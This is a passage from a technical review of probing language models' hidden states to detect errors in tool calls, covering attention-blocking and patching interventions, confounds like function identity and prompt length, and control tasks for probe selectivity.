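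These results are also a reason to prefer the middle layers to the final one, whose output later tokens can't attend to. In LLaMA-2-13B, layer 15 of 40 was the last at which the hidden state at the full stop had an influence.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used interventions to find out where a probe's error signal comes from. They tested 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions, mainly with probes on the exact answer tokens. For a probe on layer k, they blocked attention to the key words of the question in every layer up to k:

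A(i, j) = 0 for every key question token j and every later position i

In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". Luo and colleagues called the signal question-anchored if blocking these words changed the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking random words from the question had hardly any effect.

This definition guarantees some difference between the two groups, so Luo and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with one from another question, and the probe's prediction changed much more often in the question-anchored group. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's scores shifted substantially for the question-anchored group and stayed almost the same for the other group. Some signals seem to depend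 on comparing the answer with the question, while others are present in the answer itself.

Luo and colleagues also found that answers in the question-anchored group were more accurate and were about better-known subjects. They conclude that a model relies on the question when it has learned the answer, and otherwise on patterns in its own output.

A simpler explanation for much of this could be that the probe labels any answer "wrong" once the question is missing or altered. Only verdicts of "correct" would then flip, so the question-anchored group would consist of answers the probe first judged correct, which would naturally be more accurate. Comparing the two groups only among answers with the same initial verdict would help separate these explanations.

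The flow from question to answer helps detection in either case. Luo and colleagues trained a detector that adjusts how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, its AUROC on the four datasets was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than an ordinary probe's. But all these experiments measure the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer, so they show which text the signal depends on without showing whether the model uses it.

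The same method would suit tool calls. If a user asks to convert 250 euros to dollars and the model writes `convert_currency(amount=2500, from_currency="EUR", to_currency="USD")`, the call looks plausible until it is compared with the request. Researchers could block attention to the 250 and see whether a probe at the closing delimiter still flags the call. If it did, the probe's detection of the error could not depend on a comparison between the amount and the request.

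### Causal evidence for the three positions

No intervention has given direct causal evidence about errors in tool calls at any of the three positions. Wu and colleagues point out that Healy and colleagues did not test whether their signal affects the call. At the function name, interventions can change which tool the model picks, but they do not show a signal that the pick is wrong. At the argument span, no intervention on a tool call has succeeded, and the free-text results concern only the probe. The case for the closing delimiter rests on an analogy with commas and full stops.

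Patching could provide the missing evidence. Researchers could take a conversation in which the user wants dollars and prepare two versions of the call, one with `USD` and one with `GBP`, each followed by the same tool result. In cases where the model notices the wrong currency and calls the tool again, they could copy the states at the closing delimiter from the correct version into the wrong one. If the model then stopped correcting itself, that would show that it uses something in those states to respond to the error. Researchers could run the same test at the currency code, and a similar one at the function name with a wrong tool.

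The copied states might encode only the currency, and not whether it was right. A control could use the same two calls after a request that allows either currency. Any effect of patching would then have to come from the currency itself.

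## Controls: correctness or something that goes with it

A probe can get a high AUROC by detecting anything that is more common among wrong calls than correct ones, whether that is an error in the call or just the name of a function that the model often gets wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a similar case from question answering. If a benchmark mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe can predict errors by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure questions about older facts, which the model also gets wrong, breaks the link between date and correctness.

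### Where each cue would appear

A probe could detect any of five cues that correlate with correctness in a tool call, rather than correctness itself. The table shows what a probe could learn about each cue at the function name, the arguments and the closing delimiter.

| Cue | Function name | Argument span | Closing delimiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which function the model called | yes, unless several names share their first sub-token | yes, also through the argument names | yes, through attention |
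| How hard the request is | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompt length | yes | yes | yes |
| Output format | only the text before the name, such as an opening brace | quotation marks, number of arguments | all of it, including the token that closes the call |
| Quirks of the reference labels | those tied to the function or the request | also those tied to how the model wrote a value, such as the order of a list | also an omitted default value |

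In the final layer, the function's identity should be easiest to detect at the function name, because the model uses that state to predict the rest of the name. It may be harder to detect after the closing delimiter, where the next token is nearly always the same whatever the function. If some functions have much higher error rates than others, the function-name state could look like a good place to detect errors even if it contains nothing specific to the individual call.

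Labelling quirks can produce such differences between functions. If reference calls to `currency_conversion.get_rate` always include today's date and the model always omits it and relies on the default, all the model's calls to that function are labelled "wrong", and a probe can predict the label just by recognising the function.

Length limits can also distort labels. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested a small reasoning model on school maths problems. When the model could write 224 tokens, 60.6 percent of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that a program could parse were correct. Many of the earlier "errors" were answers cut off by the token limit. A benchmark's format can also create shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (2026) criticises HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, for putting correct and hallucinated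 answers in the same prompt, which lets a detector use differences in wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

### Function identity alone

Suppose a test set has 1,000 calls to `convert_currency` and 1,000 to `currency_conversion.get_rate`, and a model gets 5 percent of the `convert_currency` calls wrong and 40 percent of the `currency_conversion.get_rate` calls wrong.

| Function | Wrong calls | Correct calls |
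|---|---|---|
| `convert_currency` | 50 | 950 |
| `currency_conversion.get_rate` | 400 | 600 |

A probe that detects only the function gives every `get_rate` call the same high score and every `convert_currency` call the same low one. There are 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 pairs of a wrong call and a correct one. The probe ranks 400 × 950 = 380,000 of them correctly and 50 × 600 = 30,000 in the wrong order. The other 287,500 pairs are ties, because both calls are to the same function. With ties counted as half,

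AUROC = (380,000 + 287,500 / 2) / 697,500 = 0.75

This probe cannot distinguish a correct call from a wrong call to the same function. Its AUROC also depends on how often the model calls each function. The AUROC would be 0.70 if nine in ten calls went to `convert_currency` and 0.57 if nine in ten went to `get_rate`.

A higher score may also depend heavily on which function is called. If a probe always scores `get_rate` calls above `convert_currency` calls, an AUROC of only 0.74 within each function is enough to reach 0.85 overall.

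Healy and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.716 and 0.721 from their ten ways of pooling hidden states. If error rates differed enough among their shopping functions, a probe could score this well by recognising which function the model called. That would also explain why the ten methods scored almost the same, since a probe could identify the function from nearly all of their inputs. They don't report error rates by function, so this remains possible.

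The subject of a request can also predict errors. At the error rates that Noël measured for Llama-3.1-8B, a detector given only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.70 on an equal mix of general and finance requests. Noël's main comparison of models uses only general requests, which removes this cue, whereas Healy and colleagues pooled five subject areas.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measures how well errors can be predicted from the identifiers a model writes, using nothing else. The model received the name and description of a cyberattack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. A response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that was not in the catalogue. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier that received only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.983. This is an extreme case, because a given identifier is either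 always real or always invented, and the same one could appear in both training and test data. The equivalent in a tool call is an invented function, which a schema check would catch.

Li and colleagues then asked how much hidden states add to everything else a detector could use:

gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

Their baseline combined the prompt, the answer's identity, format and text, token scores, and agreement between samples. For identifiers, hidden states added 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. For multiple-choice questions, they added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though the gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full response. Yet hidden states on their own predicted errors better for identifiers than for multiple-choice questions, so a probe's own AUROC is a poor guide to how much it adds to a baseline.

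### Removing prompt length

A probe can predict, before Qwen3-4B writes any code, whether the model will solve a programming problem. Di Cicco tested whether only one cue, prompt length, could account for the probe's predictions, since long prompts tend to come with hard problems. A classifier given only the number of prompt tokens had an AUROC of 0.657, and three more flexible classifiers did no better.

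To remove this cue, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, predicting it from the prompt length n, and kept only what the line could not explain:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

The constants aⱼ and bⱼ came from the training problems only. Over 50 random splits of the 444 problems, the average AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, so prompt length accounts for little of the probe's success.

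The method removes only linear effects, and prompt length is only one sign of difficulty. A short prompt can pose a hard problem, and the corrected hidden states can still reflect that difficulty. Di Cicco also stopped each answer at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which problems need a long program.

Tool schemas often make up most of the prompt. A longer list of them gives the model more chances to pick the wrong tool, so prompt length could predict errors in tool calls too. The same correction would work at all three positions without any new model runs.

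### Question features and the visible text

Kirin compared hidden states with a wider range of alternatives. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and loops through the same 48 layers four times for every token. It received facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then.

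The table gives AUROCs across all questions. For pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the last column gives the share in which the correct answer scored higher.

| Input to the classifier | First set of questions | Second set | Same question, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.530 | |
| Question features | 0.686 | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 74% |
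| Hidden states, token probabilities and question features | | 0.734 | 69% |
| Weighted word counts of the same text | 0.641 | | 75% |
| DeBERTa, a language model trained on the same text | 0.770 | | 72% |

On the first set, the question features were prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required. On the second, they also included facts such as the number of rules, and Kirin combined these features with token probabilities.

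When the baseline included question features, the hidden states added 0.053 on the second set, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. They would look very informative if token probabilities were the only baseline. The probe picked the correct answer in 74 percent of the same-question pairs, so the hidden states contained more than the difficulty of the question, but counting words in the visible text worked just as well.

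The probe may mainly have detected how early an answer reached its conclusion. In 78 percent of a larger group of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe picked the correct answer in 76 percent of those pairs, but in only 52 percent of the rest. Same-question tests gave 53 percent on school maths problems and 57 percent on a second version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

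Earlier versions of Kirin's study mistakenly compressed 24,576 numbers from the hidden states together with a few surface features. In one dataset, the surface features kept only 0.011 percent of the weight, so the "combined" classifier was really a hidden-state classifier. A function's error rate, added as a baseline to the 12,288 numbers of the three-position feature, could lose its weight in the same way. Compressing only the hidden states avoids this.

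### Correct and incorrect code for the same task

Pairing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same task holds difficulty and prompt length constant. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* to look for a correctness signal in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each programming task, they subtracted the hidden state at the last token of an incorrect program from that of a correct one. They then found the direction along which these differences varied most and used it to pick the correct program out of four.

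This worked in 50 to 56 percent of BigCodeBench tasks, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and in 41 to 61 percent of HumanEval tasks. Directions from another set of Python problems worked less often, in 26 to 48 percent of BigCodeBench tasks and 32 to 40 percent of HumanEval tasks.

The programs in each pair still differ in authorship, because the correct one is the benchmark's solution and the other was written by a language model. Picking the program with the highest average token probability under the model was right in only 5 to 6 percent of BigCodeBench tasks, far below guessing. The models evidently gave higher probabilities to programs by other language models than to the benchmark's solutions, so a direction could separate the two groups by style.

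Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also ranked programs that the models had written themselves, which removes this difference in authorship. On BigCodeBench, their best ranking solved 51 percent more tasks than the model's direct answer, while picking a candidate at random solved 32 percent more. Ranking by the correctness signal therefore solved about a seventh more tasks than picking at random.

In the follow-up on robustness, Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove all style differences from the pairs. They made small edits to correct programs, such as changing `==` to `!=`, and kept the edited programs that failed the tests. That left 27,928 faulty programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. In another version, a language model also rewrote faulty programs, changing names and layout but not behaviour. The table gives accuracies averaged over four models and several ways of reading the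 states.

| Pairs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench: new pairs of the same kind | BigCodeBench: one correct program in four | HumanEval: new pairs of the same kind | HumanEval: one correct program in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small bug | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| One small bug, with rewrites | 81.7% | 19.0% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Benchmark solution and a model's failed attempt | | 56.7% | | 52.8% |

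On BigCodeBench, the direction that separated programs from their edited copies well did worse than guessing on real attempts. Part of the drop came from using edited programs to choose the layer. Using real attempts instead raised accuracy to 32.9 percent, still far below 56.7 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging independent attempts.

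An edited program often looks slightly odd, so the direction may point towards code to which the model assigns high probability. Among the real candidates, the programs that the model rates most probable are usually incorrect, which could explain why the result fell below chance.

The same problem could arise with tool calls. Changing `USD` to `GBP` in a correct currency call keeps the request, the function and the format the same. But the model might never have written `GBP` there, so its later states could reflect how unlikely the token is rather than the error. Sampling the model several times and pairing its own correct and wrong calls would be a better test.

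### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea with probes that predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, each distinct word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The tags have no meaning, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

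selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large networks predict random tags almost as well. Neither dropout, which switches off random units during training, nor stopping the training early reliably helped. Healy and colleagues rely mainly on these two methods to control a network with 512 hidden units. But they had only about 1,450 training calls, and Hewitt and Liang found that small training sets can make a probe more selective.

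Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, but those on the second were 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because words are easier to recognise in the first. A comparison of the three positions in a tool call could be misleading in the same way if the function name is easier to recognise at some positions than at others.

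For tool calls, the direct equivalent is to label each function "wrong" or "correct" at random, train the probe on some calls and test it on new calls to the same functions. A probe on the function-name state would probably do very well, because it only has to recognise the name. That would show the probe can memorise functions, but not that it does so when trained on the real labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. States copied from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC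 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For tool calls, researchers could shuffle the labels among calls to the same function. Each function would keep its error rate, but the labels would no longer depend on the individual call. With the two currency functions, a probe trained on shuffled labels could still reach 0.75. If a probe trained on the real labels scored 0.85, its selectivity would be 0.10. Averaging over many shuffles would make the result more reliable, since one shuffle can give a high or low score by chance.

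The three-position feature has 12,288 inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, three times the 4,096 of a single state. With 1,450 training calls, even a linear probe on one state has enough weights to fit almost any set of labels, so memorisation is possible without the extra inputs. But the extra inputs give the probe two more states from which to recognise the function, and they increase the first layer of Healy and colleagues' network from 2.1 to 6.3 million weights.

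A control could test whether the function-name and argument states add anything about the call itself. Researchers could join the closing-delimiter state of one call to those two states from a different call to the same function, which would keep the number of inputs and the amount of information about the function the same. If the real three-position feature did no better than this control, the two added positions would have contributed nothing specific to the call.

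### Controls in the tool-call studies

The tool-call studies ran some of these controls.

| Study | Kept together in the data split | Baselines without hidden states | Tests on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and colleagues | nothing reported | agreement of three samples | none |
| Noël and colleagues | identical reference calls | token probabilities, agreement of samples, attention graphs | BFCL, possibly with new training |
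| Yeats and colleagues | nothing | perplexity | other error types, other dataset |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | all steps of a task | token probabilities, entropy, agreement of samples | attacks on the agent |

Neither these splits nor the one Ke and colleagues used holds out whole functions, so the same function can appear in both training and test data. Healy and colleagues, Yeats and colleagues, and Bhandari and Lingthep don't report baselines using function identity or a text-only classifier. Wu and colleagues ran such baselines and found that the make-up of the tool list explained most of their signal on BFCL.

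The best evidence that probes don't rely only on function identity comes from the transfer tests between BFCL and Glaive by Yeats and colleagues. Error rates learned for one dataset's functions are of little use on the other, yet probes still reached about 0.70 to 0.75 at the best layers. Part of this could come from traits that error-prone functions share across datasets, such as arguments that accept free text. Their results on wrong values also partly address the concern that probes only detect format errors, since these calls have the right types and argument names, and probes detected them almost as well as errors in general.

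A probe may be detecting how hard a request is rather than whether the answer is correct. The best evidence against this comes from outside tool calls. Orgad and colleagues' probe could pick correct answers from 30 attempts at the same question, and Kirin's could do so on logic problems. Ke and colleagues' 16 answers per request would allow the same test on tool calls. Software can still use a detector that recognises only hard requests to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. But if the software has the model try again, the detector will flag the second attempt too, even if it is correct.

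The signal may also come from the text rather than from anything specific to the model that wrote it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had a different model read the finished answers and trained probes on that model's hidden states. AUROC fell by only about 0.02. An error detector can be useful either way, but a similar result for tool calls would mean that the probe doesn't depend on the writing model's uncertainty.

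Bhandari and Lingthep found that probes trained on normal tool use did not reliably detect wrong calls when the agent was under attack. A probe's success on ordinary data therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work when conditions differ from those in training.

The doubt about reference labels is the least well answered. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that their labels inherit mistakes from the dataset and from the rules for comparing calls. The transfer tests by Yeats and colleagues don't resolve this doubt, because they used BFCL's comparison program for both datasets. A direct test would run the probe on calls that the program rejects but a person accepts, such as a `get_rate` call that leaves out today's date. If the probe flagged these as often as real errors, it would have learned the comparison rules along with, or instead of, correctness.
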